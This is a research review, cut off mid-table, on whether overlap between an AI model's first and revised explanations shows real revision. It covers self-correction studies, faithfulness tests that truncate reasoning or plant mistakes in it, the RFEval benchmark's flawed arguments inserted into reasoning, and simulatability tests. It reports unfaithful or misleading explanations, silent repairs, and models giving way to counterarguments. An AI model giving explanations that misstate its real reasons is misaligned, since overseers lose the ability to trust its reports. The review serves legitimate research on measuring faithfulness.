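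A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the harmful ones. On negations the score did slightly worse than guessing. It did far worse on weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and changed quantities, which mostly scored as *more* similar to the original than the faithful rewrites did. This is a problem for explanation overlap, since correcting a premise often means changing only a quantity. In the remainder problem from Kumar and colleagues, the whole repair was to replace an 8 with a 1.

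Surrounding text makes a negation even harder to detect from a similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants for former Fulbright scholars. Inserting "not", so that funding may *not* be available, produced a sentence with a similarity of 0.98 to the original, while a light edit that kept the meaning scored 0.96.

Good self-correction should produce small edits. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides the task into detecting an error, locating it, and correcting it, none of which requires much new text. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models wrote their reasoning as separate steps, looked for the faulty one, and achieved a net gain in accuracy without outside help. A model that has located an error can keep the steps before it and rewrite the rest. If the error is in the eighth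 of ten equally long steps, the first seven stay the same word for word, so a second attempt of the same length has a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7, even if nothing else matches. If the error is in the tenth step, the score is at least 0.9, so a model that precisely corrects a late error can score almost the same as one that leaves its reasoning unchanged.

### New words for the same reasons

People tend to reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but to restate it by writing a new sentence. In Frias's sentence pairs, a typical reversal had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, while a complete and faithful restatement had one of about 0.06. Frias then tested whether embedding similarity could overcome this difference in wording, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful restatement scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal (0.5 is chance). In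 13 of the 18 combinations of nine encoder set-ups and two tasks, the AUROC was exactly zero, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every restatement.

This result reflects the choice of sentences as much as the encoders. Frias also built a balanced set with four variants of each original, stating the same or the opposite decision in similar or different words. Within each level of word overlap, the AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 when reversals were compared directly with paraphrases that had the same high word overlap. So some encoders do capture the difference in meaning, but in ordinary text a difference in wording easily outweighs it.

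The balanced set has only 80 pairs, all from one project, and they are short statements rather than explanations. A model asked to justify an answer twice may also stay much closer to its first wording than a person who restates an instruction from scratch. Frias's experiment shows that the errors can be large enough to reverse a ranking, but not how often that happens with real explanations.

Revising an answer in conversation also introduces new wording. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models with counterarguments and found that responses in which the model gave way contained about six times as many phrases such as "you are right" and "upon reconsideration" as responses in which it held firm. These phrases lower the overlap with the first explanation without adding a reason. But the responses that held firm were consistently longer, and extra length also lowers ROUGE-L. A model that defends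 its old argument at length could therefore score lower than one that gives in.

The judge study by Tapwal and colleagues looks like the most dramatic case of models rewriting their explanations without revising their judgments. Five small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, judged pairs of summaries and explained each verdict in two to four sentences. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases written by the same model, so neither deserved to win. When labels did not change the verdict, the average distance between the explanations written with and without them was still about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, for every judge and every kind of label.

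A separate score measured whether the explanation had moved towards the label that the cue favoured. It was 1 if the explanation's embedding was closer to the description of that label and 0 if it was closer to the description of the opposite label. Mistral-7B averaged about 0.43 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.25 to 0.35, while the other three judges stayed between 0 and 0.10. The judges rewrote their explanations to about the same extent but differed considerably in how closely the new text matched the label. If that is right, the amount of rewriting is a poor guide to how the label affected the content.

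The distances of 0.75 and 0.81 are hard to believe. Tapwal and colleagues define distance as (1 − cos)/2, so these values imply cosines of −0.50 and −0.62. In Jeripity Venkata's data, even explanations of unrelated questions had an average cosine of +0.14, which would be a distance of 0.43. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries are unlikely to be further apart than that. Tapwal and colleagues also report distances of only 0.08 to 0.28 in tests with padded or more assertive summaries. The larger figures may be on a different scale, such as 1 − cos, but that would still put the similarity at only 0.19 to 0.25.

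The label score is also hard to interpret. Random matching would give about 0.5, so even Mistral's explanations were closer to the *opposite* label more often than not. This result needs to be compared with the same score for explanations written without labels, but Tapwal and colleagues define the score only for labelled ones, and they give no confidence intervals. Their design is a good way to look for spurious revisions, but the figure of 0.75 to 0.81 is not reliable evidence of how common they are.

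### Revising an answer or answering again

A stronger version of the objection is that models often don't revise at all. Asked to reconsider, they answer the question again (*re-generation*), and any difference between the two explanations is the difference between two attempts. This suspicion dates from the first tests of self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two rounds of self-review lowered GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's on common-sense questions from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues suggested that a request for review acts as an extra prompt, which may pull the model away from its best response to the question.

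Those models are long out of date. In 2026, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found that self-correction improved results over ordinary prompting, most consistently on tasks where answers are easy to verify. But it didn't compare self-correction with sampling more answers, so the gains don't show that models were repairing their first attempts.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with people as well as models. Five models and a group of non-expert crowdworkers answered each question once and explained their answer in a sentence or two. In a second pass, they saw the question again with an earlier response and decided whether to keep or change the answer. The earlier response was their own, another model's, or another person's. As a control, the models also answered the questions again without seeing an earlier response. The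 researchers ran both conditions ten times per model.

There were three tasks. MalAlgoQA has 709 questions, each with a mathematics problem, a selected answer that may be wrong, and four possible lines of reasoning. The task is to identify the line of reasoning that leads to the selected answer. In the second task, participants estimated the reviewer's rating, from 1 to 10, for each of 908 IMDb film reviews. TISER has 250 free-form questions about the order of events, and a language model judged whether the answers were right.

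| Model | MalAlgoQA accuracy, afresh → reflecting | IMDb squared error, afresh → reflecting | TISER accuracy, afresh → reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8% → 74.2% | 1.747 → 1.884 | 47.1% → 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7% → 76.2% | 1.967 → 2.240 | 49.4% → 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 80.9% | 1.592 → 2.048 | 53.0% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% → 79.2% | 1.742 → 2.013 | 52.6% → 52.8% |
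| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% → 95.4% | 1.814 → 1.958 | 54.0% → 53.6% |

Reflection never significantly beat a fresh answer on MalAlgoQA or IMDb. On MalAlgoQA, the only significant difference was that Claude scored two points lower when it reflected. On IMDb, all five models had significantly higher error when they reflected. Tao and colleagues later ran two newer models on MalAlgoQA, and accuracy fell between the first and second pass by 0.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.1 points for GPT-5.2.

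The paper extends the conclusion to TISER and states that reflection produced no significant gain in any setting, but its own table contradicts this. Claude gained 1.8 points on TISER with a p-value of 0.0018, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all fifteen comparisons. The gain amounts to four or five questions out of 250, and the test covers variation between runs, not between sets of questions, so Claude might not gain on a different set.

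The human participants improved on all three tasks. Their accuracy on MalAlgoQA, for example, rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. Tao and colleagues take this as an example of real revision. But they report no control in which people answered again without an earlier response, so some of the improvement may come from reading the question twice.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the models were just answering again, either. A model could carefully correct some answers and spoil as many others without changing its score. The results do show that a second explanation is not evidence of a better one. Flips can also be frequent. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Qwen3-Plus changed between 64% and 85% of its answers after self-reflection alone, depending on the subject.

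### Drift towards the typical explanation

Tao and colleagues also looked at the explanations. For each MalAlgoQA question, they sampled explanations that the model wrote without access to its first response and averaged their embeddings. Call this average μ, the model's typical explanation for that question. They measured the cosine distance of the first-pass explanation from μ (d₁) and that of the explanation written on reflection (d₂), and defined the drift as

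Δ = d₂ − d₁

Negative drift means the second explanation was closer to the typical one. The average drift was negative for every model, from −0.113 for GPT-4o to −0.178 for DeepSeek-R1. For people it was +0.086, a slight movement away from it.

Re-generation could produce a spurious revision. Suppose a model's first explanation follows an unusual line of reasoning and its second follows the model's usual one. The wording changes and overlap falls, even if the model detected no error in the first explanation. The usual reasoning may be no better, and might even be worse, as on IMDb, where the second ratings were further from the truth.

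The study does not report the similarity between first and second explanations, so it is unclear how much overlap would fall. The drift alone guarantees only a small fall. If the first explanation lay at a distance of 0.300 from the average and the second at 0.187 (a drift of −0.113), their angles to the average would be about 46° and 36°. The two explanations would then be at least 10° apart, so their similarity could be as high as 0.985. They could also be much further apart, since two texts can lie at similar distances from the average but in different directions.

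The prompts make overlap hard to interpret in this experiment. They instruct the model not to simply copy the earlier explanation, so low overlap would partly reflect compliance with that instruction. They also present the earlier response as another annotator's work, even when the model wrote it, and instruct the model to agree or disagree. Models find fault more readily with text presented as someone else's. When Tao and colleagues repeated the IMDb task with a neutral prompt, which called for a change only if the model identified a specific error, the models revised far less, and accuracy still fell but by a smaller amount.

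Differences between the prompts may well explain the drift too. If reflecting were no different from drawing another response at random, the first and second explanations would on average be equally far from μ, and the drift would be zero. So something systematic distinguishes the second pass, and the instructions are an obvious candidate. Tao and colleagues describe the explanations behind μ as "unconditioned second-pass" samples but don't specify the prompt. If that prompt resembled the second-pass instructions more than the first-pass ones, the shared instructions alone could bring the second explanation closer to μ. One could check this by measuring how far one more fresh sample, written under the same prompt, lies from μ. If it is as close as the explanations written on reflection, the drift has nothing to do with reflection.

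The result may also have a more benign cause. A model that reads an unusual explanation and adds its usual points will write something in between, which is closer to the average. Tao and colleagues mention reduced variance and anchoring on the earlier text as alternatives. They don't explain how they estimated a typical *human* explanation for each question, which makes the contrast with people even weaker.

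### Whether models revise the right answers

The same study appears to provide good evidence against blind re-generation. On MalAlgoQA, models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones. The ratio would be 1 if changes were unrelated to correctness, and on IMDb it was only about 0.9 to 1.6. Tao and colleagues conclude that models can detect their errors on the mathematical task but often fail to fix them.

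The changes on MalAlgoQA were clearly not scattered at random. But answering afresh would concentrate them on wrong answers too, because models tend to be wrong where they are unsure, and that is where a second attempt is likely to differ. The expected ratio follows from simple arithmetic. Take 100 answers, of which 75 are right and 25 wrong. If accuracy stays the same, as many answers must go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, say five each way. The model has then changed 5 of 75 correct answers (6.7%) and 5 of 25 wrong ones (20%), a ratio of 3. In general, if a is the share of correct answers and accuracy doesn't change, the ratio is at least

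a / (1 − a)

and it is higher if some wrong answers change to other wrong answers. First-pass accuracy in the study ran from 75.0% for Mistral Large to 94.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which gives minimum ratios of 3 and about 18. The reported range of 3 to 21 is close to what plain re-generation would produce, so it is weak evidence that the models noticed their mistakes.

In a further experiment, Tao and colleagues tested whether models could fix errors without having to notice them first. They told the models whether each first answer was right or wrong, but not what the right answer was. Guessing among the other three options would correct 33.3% of errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 37.2%, which suggests some ability to repair an answer. GPT-4o was at chance with 33.4%, and Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17%. Researchers can't use an overlap score to distinguish a repaired answer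 from a lucky guess with a new justification.

### What better scores can fix

Defenders of the measure can answer much of this criticism by pointing to Jeripity Venkata's precautions, which were to use embeddings, delete attribution phrases, and compare against same-answer pairs.

Frias's results show that a good choice of encoder helps, but no single threshold worked for both pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording. The best threshold differed between the two groups by 0.11 to 0.56. Frias also tried a rule that uses both cosine similarity and word overlap. It classified 75.0% of pairs correctly on the first set of rewrites (averaged over harmful and faithful ones), but only 53.3% on a second set from a separate writing session, where guessing would give 50%.

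An alternative is natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one text implies or contradicts the other. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) acknowledges that such methods distinguish a paraphrase from a different stance better than cosine similarity does. In Frias's test, however, one such model's AUROC fell from 0.831 on the first set to 0.533 on the second. The second set had only 40 pairs and the estimate is imprecise, so this doesn't rule out the approach, but it shows that a good result on one set of texts may not carry over to another.

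Deleting the conclusion, as in the train example, doesn't help when the decisive step is somewhere else, and it can do harm when the last sentence contains the decision, as in the Seki pair.

The strongest part of the defence is the comparison with same-answer pairs, which show how much a model rewords its explanations when its answer stays the same. If regenerating an explanation lowers overlap equally in same-answer and changed-answer pairs, it doesn't affect the average difference between the two groups. But low overlap in any single pair could still come from rewording, and the comparison doesn't help detect revisions in reasoning that overlap misses.

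A much larger comparison has the same limitation. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), models gave moral verdicts on the same stories twice, reasoning once in English and once in Chinese. The more similar the two chains of thought, the less often the verdict changed, so similarity is somewhat informative. But among the most similar quarter of about 13,000 pairs, the verdict flipped in 14.5%, or 471 cases. When the explanations accompanying the verdicts were also among the most similar, the rate fell to 2.9%. Finding out how many of the 471 flips were decided by a single changed judgement would require reading the pairs.

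## How overlap relates to the faithfulness of explanations

Many researchers consider an explanation faithful only if the reasons it gives helped cause the model's answer. If a model writes that it rejected a claim because the dates didn't fit, the explanation is faithful only if the dates contributed to the rejection. To test this, a researcher has to change the dates and see whether the model still rejects the claim, or examine the model's internal computation. Overlap only compares one explanation with another, and two false explanations can agree perfectly. This would be true even of a score that ignored wording and compared only the stated reasons.

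### Faithfulness, plausibility and self-consistency

The faithfulness of an explanation depends on how the text relates to the usually hidden process that produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with plausibility and self-consistency, which people can judge from a model's outputs alone. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, and a model is *self-consistent* if its outputs agree with one another.

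Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argued that the published tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead. In one such test, an experimenter inserts a few words into a question. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation fails. The test compares the model's outputs before and after the edit but doesn't examine how the model computed them. A model could pass even if it used unrelated internal processes to choose answers and compose explanations, as long as the results matched. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The results differed widely between tests, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property.

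Explanation overlap is a self-consistency measure too, and a crude one. The inserted-word test at least depends on whether the explanation mentions something specific.

Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They are convincing that it isn't sufficient, but their claim that it is necessary needs a qualification. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. This doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful, since both may accurately describe closely balanced evidence.

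Parcalabescu and Frank also propose a measure that gets closer to the model's internal computation. It estimates how much each word of the input contributes to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two patterns. The contributions are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. If φⱼ is the contribution of word j, its share is

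rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|

which puts the answer and the explanation on the same scale. A model that based a diagnosis on the patient's age, but drew its explanation mainly from the blood pressure reading, would score low. Parcalabescu and Frank still call this a measure of self-consistency. They leave open how far the two processes may differ before an explanation stops being faithful.

### High and low overlap when the cause is known

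Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and we know what determines each decision. The model refuses an applicant whose monthly income is listed as 2,900 because the minimum is 3,000. She corrects the figure to 3,100, and the model approves the loan. Its new explanation differs from the old one only in the income figure and the use of "above" instead of "below". The overlap is high, and both explanations are faithful because they describe the comparison that determined the decision.

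Suppose a model decides applications by postcode. An applicant moves house, and the model's decision changes from refusal to approval. Both explanations list the same income, savings and employment record, so their overlap is high, but neither mentions the postcode, which caused the change.

Low overlap doesn't show whether explanations are faithful either. If a refused applicant finds a guarantor, the model may approve the loan for that reason and write a new explanation about the guarantor. Both explanations can be faithful although they share little text. But a model that decides by postcode could also replace its paragraph about income with one about the applicant's long career. The overlap would again be low, and both explanations would be unfaithful.

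A reader can't reliably tell the faithful pairs from the unfaithful ones by the explanations alone. The postcode's effect shows only when someone varies the postcode and holds everything else fixed. Similarly, a researcher can test whether an answer depends on an explanation written before it by changing the explanation and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

### Four ways to edit a chain of thought

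In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues applied four such edits to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging about four sentences each. They asked for the final answer separately so that they could replace the chain with an edited version before the model answered.

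In the truncation test, the researchers cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model already gave its final answer at that point, the remaining sentences made no difference to the answer. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions.

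Another model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The edited sentence gave 20% instead of 24%. The original model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%, so it was evidently using the chain. Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same after a mistake against the position of the mistake, and measured the area above the curve. A value of 0 means that no mistake changed the answer. AQuA scored 0.52 and the easiest science questions scored 0.07.

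In the paraphrase test, a model that hadn't seen the question reworded the beginning of the chain of thought, and the original model completed it. Accuracy stayed close to normal on almost all tasks, so the exact phrasing probably didn't carry hidden information.

A filler text test checked whether the model benefits merely from having more text to process before it answers. The test replaced the whole chain of thought with dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy didn't improve, and on some tasks it fell slightly.

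The paraphrase test poses a problem for any score based on wording. Lanham and colleagues illustrate their edits with the question of what 5! (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5) equals. The table adds each edited chain's word-level ROUGE-L score against the original.

| Version of the chain | Final answer | ROUGE-L with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "1x2x3x4x5 = 120" | 120 | 1.000 |
| Mistake: "1x2x3x4x5 = 100" | 100 | 0.833 |
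| Paraphrase: "1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5 = 120" | 120 | 0.500 |

The original has 12 words, including its restatement of the problem and its conclusion. The version with the mistake also has 12 words and shares 10 of them, in order, with the original, so its overlap is 20/24. The paraphrase has 28 words and also shares 10, so its overlap is 20/40. The edit that changes the answer therefore has a higher overlap than the paraphrase, which keeps the answer the same.

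This example is constructed, and the experimental result also has limits. Lanham and colleagues measured accuracy after paraphrasing, which can stay the same even when individual answers change, if the gains and losses cancel out. On some tasks, the chain of thought barely affected accuracy. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without it, so rewording it could do little harm. AQuA is a better test because the chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Rewording had little effect there too.

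None of the four tests establishes faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the model's reasoning, and they offer each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. An answer can depend on a chain of thought that omits something important, such as the postcode in the loan example. A chain written after the model has settled on an answer can still accurately describe how the model reached it.

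### RFEval: planting an argument for another answer

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) applied the idea of inserting a mistake to large reasoning models. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 screened the arguments, and eight graduate students checked a sample of 70.

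Each of the 12 open models first solved the problem normally. In a second run, Han and colleagues placed the flawed argument directly after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so that the model would continue it as its own. They then divided each response into reasoning, an optional explanation and a final answer. The o3 model labelled the *stance* of each part (the answer it supports) and recorded whether a part that changed the stance identified what was wrong with the earlier text. Compared with human annotators, o3's stance labels had an F1 score of 0.952, and its judgements about whether a flaw was identified were 93.8% accurate.

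A response is *stance-consistent* if all its parts support the same answer, or if the model explains any change. The planted argument has *causal influence* if the stance of the reasoning or of the answer differs from the first run. The model counts as faithful on a problem if

RF = χ(o) ∧ χ(o′) ∧ κ(o, o′)

where χ(o) and χ(o′) mean that the first and second responses are stance-consistent, and κ means that the planted argument had an influence. Problems on which the planted argument supports the model's original answer don't count, because an unchanged answer would then be uninformative.

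For a model that originally answered B and receives an argument for C, the definition gives these verdicts:

| New reasoning | New answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Builds on the argument for C | C | Faithful, even though C is wrong |
| Builds on the argument for C | B, without a reason for the change | Unfaithful: the answer departs from the reasoning |
| Returns to B without mentioning the flaw | B | Unfaithful: the model repaired the flaw silently |
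| Identifies the flaw and returns to B | B | Unfaithful: the planted argument had no influence |

The last result is hard to accept. A model that finds a planted error, explains it and returns to the right answer has reasoned well and openly, but it fails under the formula as written because nothing changed from the first run.

Across all models and tasks, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. Faithfulness ranged from 26.1% for Mistral's Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. It was lowest in code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest in law (70.2%). The most common failure was inconsistency after the planted argument. A lack of influence came second, so the questionable verdict probably explains only a minority of the failures. It might still matter a good deal in mathematics, where a flawed step is easier to identify than in a legal argument.

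Training also affected faithfulness. In two model families, Han and colleagues compared versions trained only on worked examples with versions that then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct answers. Reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness from 60.1% to 46.3% in one family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. Rewards for correct answers do little to keep a model's written reasoning consistent with those answers. After controlling for model and task, Han and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy and faithfulness.

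Stance labels could help detect answer-only changes because they don't depend on wording. If the two responses in a flip pair give opposite answers but their reasoning takes the same stance, the reasoning and answer must be mismatched in at least one response, unless that response explains the difference. Han and colleagues found cases, mostly in the Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, where the planted argument changed the stance of the answer but not of the reasoning. Jeripity Venkata searched for such mismatches and found almost none.

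A stance is only the conclusion that the reasoning supports. A model can change it by adding one sentence to the same list of facts, as in the Seki pair. That pair would score as almost unchanged on overlap and completely reversed on stance labels, but neither measure shows whether the model had a new reason.

### Rewriting an explanation to support another option

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues investigated whether models answer better when the examples in a prompt come with explanations. They selected faithful explanations using two automatic scores, both of which involve rewriting. The model first explains its choice of, say, option B. In a new session, the same model rewrites this explanation to support option D, keeping "the same style and structure". It then answers the original question with the rewritten explanation provided.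 If the answer changes, the original explanation passes.

The second score uses a stricter version, adapted from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024). The model must make as few edits as possible, and its answer must change to the intended option.

These instructions are designed to produce two explanations with high overlap and opposite conclusions. If the answer flips, this counts as evidence for faithfulness, because the model responded to the small part of the text that changed. A researcher who used overlap to detect answer-only changes would interpret the same pair of texts the opposite way. In the rewriting test, the explanation is edited before the model answers, so we know that the edit changed the answer. In an ordinary flip pair, something else may have changed both the text and the answer.

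However, the test shows only that a model will follow an explanation placed in its prompt, which it might also do with an explanation it didn't write. It doesn't show that the original explanation influenced the original answer. In this study, the explanation often couldn't have, because the models chose an answer first and explained it afterwards. When a model had answered wrongly, Dhaini and colleagues had it write a new explanation for the correct option, so some of the "self-explanations" in their prompts support answers that the model never gave.

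They adapted the stricter version from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, which was cautious about this kind of use. That study applied consistency checks to explanations with a fixed form, such as a list of the most important words. It concluded that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations, because such checks can't evaluate them.

The two scores disagreed on 50.4% of explanations, averaged over four models and six datasets. This isn't a direct comparison of the two rewriting tests, because the first score averages its rewriting test with two others, one that checks whether the explanation can answer questions derived from it and one that checks whether the model detects when important words are missing. Still, if either score classified half the explanations as faithful, chance alone would produce about the same rate of disagreement.

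The cut-off may explain part of the disagreement between the two scores. The first score is continuous, and Dhaini and colleagues called an explanation faithful if it reached the 75th percentile, intending to select the top quarter. But on grade-school mathematics, 158 of Mistral-7B's 250 explanations passed on the first score and failed on the second, so at least 63% reached the cut-off, presumably because many had the same score. Dhaini and colleagues advise treating such disagreement as uncertainty in the measurement, and they acknowledge that neither score reveals the model's hidden reasoning.

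### Unnatural text and silent repairs

Every test so far inserts text that the model might never have written, so its response may reflect the strangeness of the text as well as the argument in it. Lanham and colleagues suspect this happened with the rows of dots, which lowered accuracy on some tasks and are unlike anything a model normally reads. They also judged that their inserted mistakes were plausible at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth may have looked out of place. The arguments in RFEval are more polished, but o3 wrote them, and another model may detect that the style isn't its own.

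Silent repair is harder to deal with. Suppose a chain of thought contains the line "1x2x3x4x5 = 100" and the model still answers 120. It may have ignored the chain, which would count against faithfulness. Or it may have read the line, detected the error and recalculated without writing the correction down. In that case it did use the chain, but its written reasoning no longer shows how it reached the answer. In RFEval, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often dropped the planted argument when they began their own reasoning, without identifying the flaw. The benchmark can detect unexplained repairs, but it can't show what the model computed to make them.

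Parcalabescu and Frank raise a related objection to the 2023 tests that inserted mistakes into a model's chain of thought. If the model can answer the question without a chain of thought, an unchanged answer may mean only that it relied on the question. Inserting a mistake is therefore more informative when the model needs the chain than when the question is easy.

### Predicting answers to related questions

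Another approach, called *counterfactual simulatability*, leaves the explanation unchanged and tests whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. If a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with otherwise similar data. If the answer stays the same, the explanation has misled the observer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They converted existing datasets on health, business and ethics into questions with two possible answers, such as whether an employee is likely to leave a company. Each of their 7,000 pairs consists of a question and a related one that differs in at most two features. The test has four steps:

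1. The model answers the original question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and the related question, and predicts what the first model will answer.
3. The predictor does this again with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the related question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score, *normalized simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

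NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, they recover 10 of the 30 missing percentage points, a gain of 33%. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictors.

Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model. Averaged over five predictors, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. The smallest models had the lowest gains, but among the commercial models there was no clear relation between size and gain.

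Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the related question wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Under the stated principle, it would have continued into the women, so the principle can't fully explain the first choice. This is true whether the model's second explanation repeated the principle or was entirely new.

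An explanation might help the predictor only because it contains relevant information about the subject. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five model families. They infer that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outside observer lacks, which may be right. But the borrowed explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of the benefit came from something another model could also supply, such as a sensible account of which features matter for the diagnosis.

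Random variation also limits the score, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly, however faithful its explanations are. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, while Qwen's explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the same predictor would have reached 91.0%, while the explanations achieved 34.9%. Most of the shortfall from 100% therefore had causes other than random variation.

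In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that a model's explanations helped both people and models predict its answers, although the models being predicted were older (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3). They used yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and varied them in seven ways, for instance by replacing "all" with "some". The benefit depended on the type of variation and on the predictor. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker predicting model and by about 15 for a stronger one, because the stronger model already predicted well without them.

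They also found almost no difference between explanations written before the answer and those written after it. The average gains were 30.2 and 31.5 points with the weaker predictor, and 14.9 and 15.6 with the stronger one. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it. Simulatability therefore measures how well an explanation describes a model's behaviour, not whether it caused the answer.

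In a summary of their paper on the forum LessWrong, Mayne and colleagues defend this as the right target. They distinguish *causal* faithfulness, which requires the explanation to contribute to the answer, from *explanatory* faithfulness, which requires only that it describe the reasoning accurately. They argue that as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down, their explanations will contribute less to their answers, but we will still want to know whether the explanations are accurate. On this view, an unchanged answer after a planted mistake doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful. Comparing two texts is still no more conclusive, though, because an accurate description has to match something outside the text. In these experiments, that was the model's answer to another question.

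### Overlap as a way to choose cases for testing

The best argument for overlap is that it needs only two saved texts, so researchers can apply it to old conversations and to models that are no longer available. The stronger tests are much harder to run. Mayne and colleagues needed two predictions from each of five predictors for 7,000 pairs, or 70,000 predictions for every model they evaluated. RFEval requires control over the text inside a model's reasoning, which the makers of closed models often prevent by checking that the text is genuine. Han and colleagues tried presenting the planted argument in an ordinary conversation instead, but the models frequently treated it as the user's opinion.

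A researcher with thousands of flips could therefore use overlap to decide which ones to examine. In Jeripity Venkata's data, a threshold of 0.85 would cut the number of flip pairs to test by two thirds. Nobody has checked whether answer-only changes are more common above the threshold than below it, so we don't know if it would select the right ones. It would miss cases like the bank's model that bases decisions on postcode and generates a new false justification each time. The researcher could estimate how many such cases the threshold misses by also testing a random sample of low-scoring pairs.

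The Seki pair would suit a causal test. A researcher could supply the shared facts about his life, leave out the closing sentence, and let the model finish the response many times under each of the two prompts. If it accepted the false claim much more often under one prompt, the facts alone couldn't explain the difference. If a closed model doesn't allow this, a predictor could read the explanation from the conversation and guess whether the model would still accept the claim if told to rely on its own knowledge. Unlike the overlap score, the result would depend on whether the explanation contains information about what changes the model's answer.

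## Whether the new reasoning comes before or after the new answer

A completely rewritten explanation is no evidence that a model revised its reasoning if its new answer was already determined before it wrote the explanation. Much of the disagreement about explanation overlap depends on how often this happens. If it usually does, an overlap score only compares two justifications and reveals little about the decision, whether the score is high or low. Differences between the explanations are more informative if models reach their answers through writing. Having the explanation appear before the answer doesn't show that this happened, because a model can already be likely to give a particular answer while it writes the chain of thought leading up to it.

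### Stopping a model partway

*Forced answer completion* extends the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues. The experimenter stops the model after each sentence of its reasoning, adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete the answer. This gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, ..., Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. If the series is C, C, B, D, D, D, the third of the five sentences was the last to change the answer.

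Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method on small and mid-sized open models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. Answers sometimes changed for a sentence or two and then changed back, so the researchers also did a separate count of only the changes that lasted for several sentences. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

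The average conceals large differences between the four tasks:

| Task | Queries in which Qwen3-4B's answer changed | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
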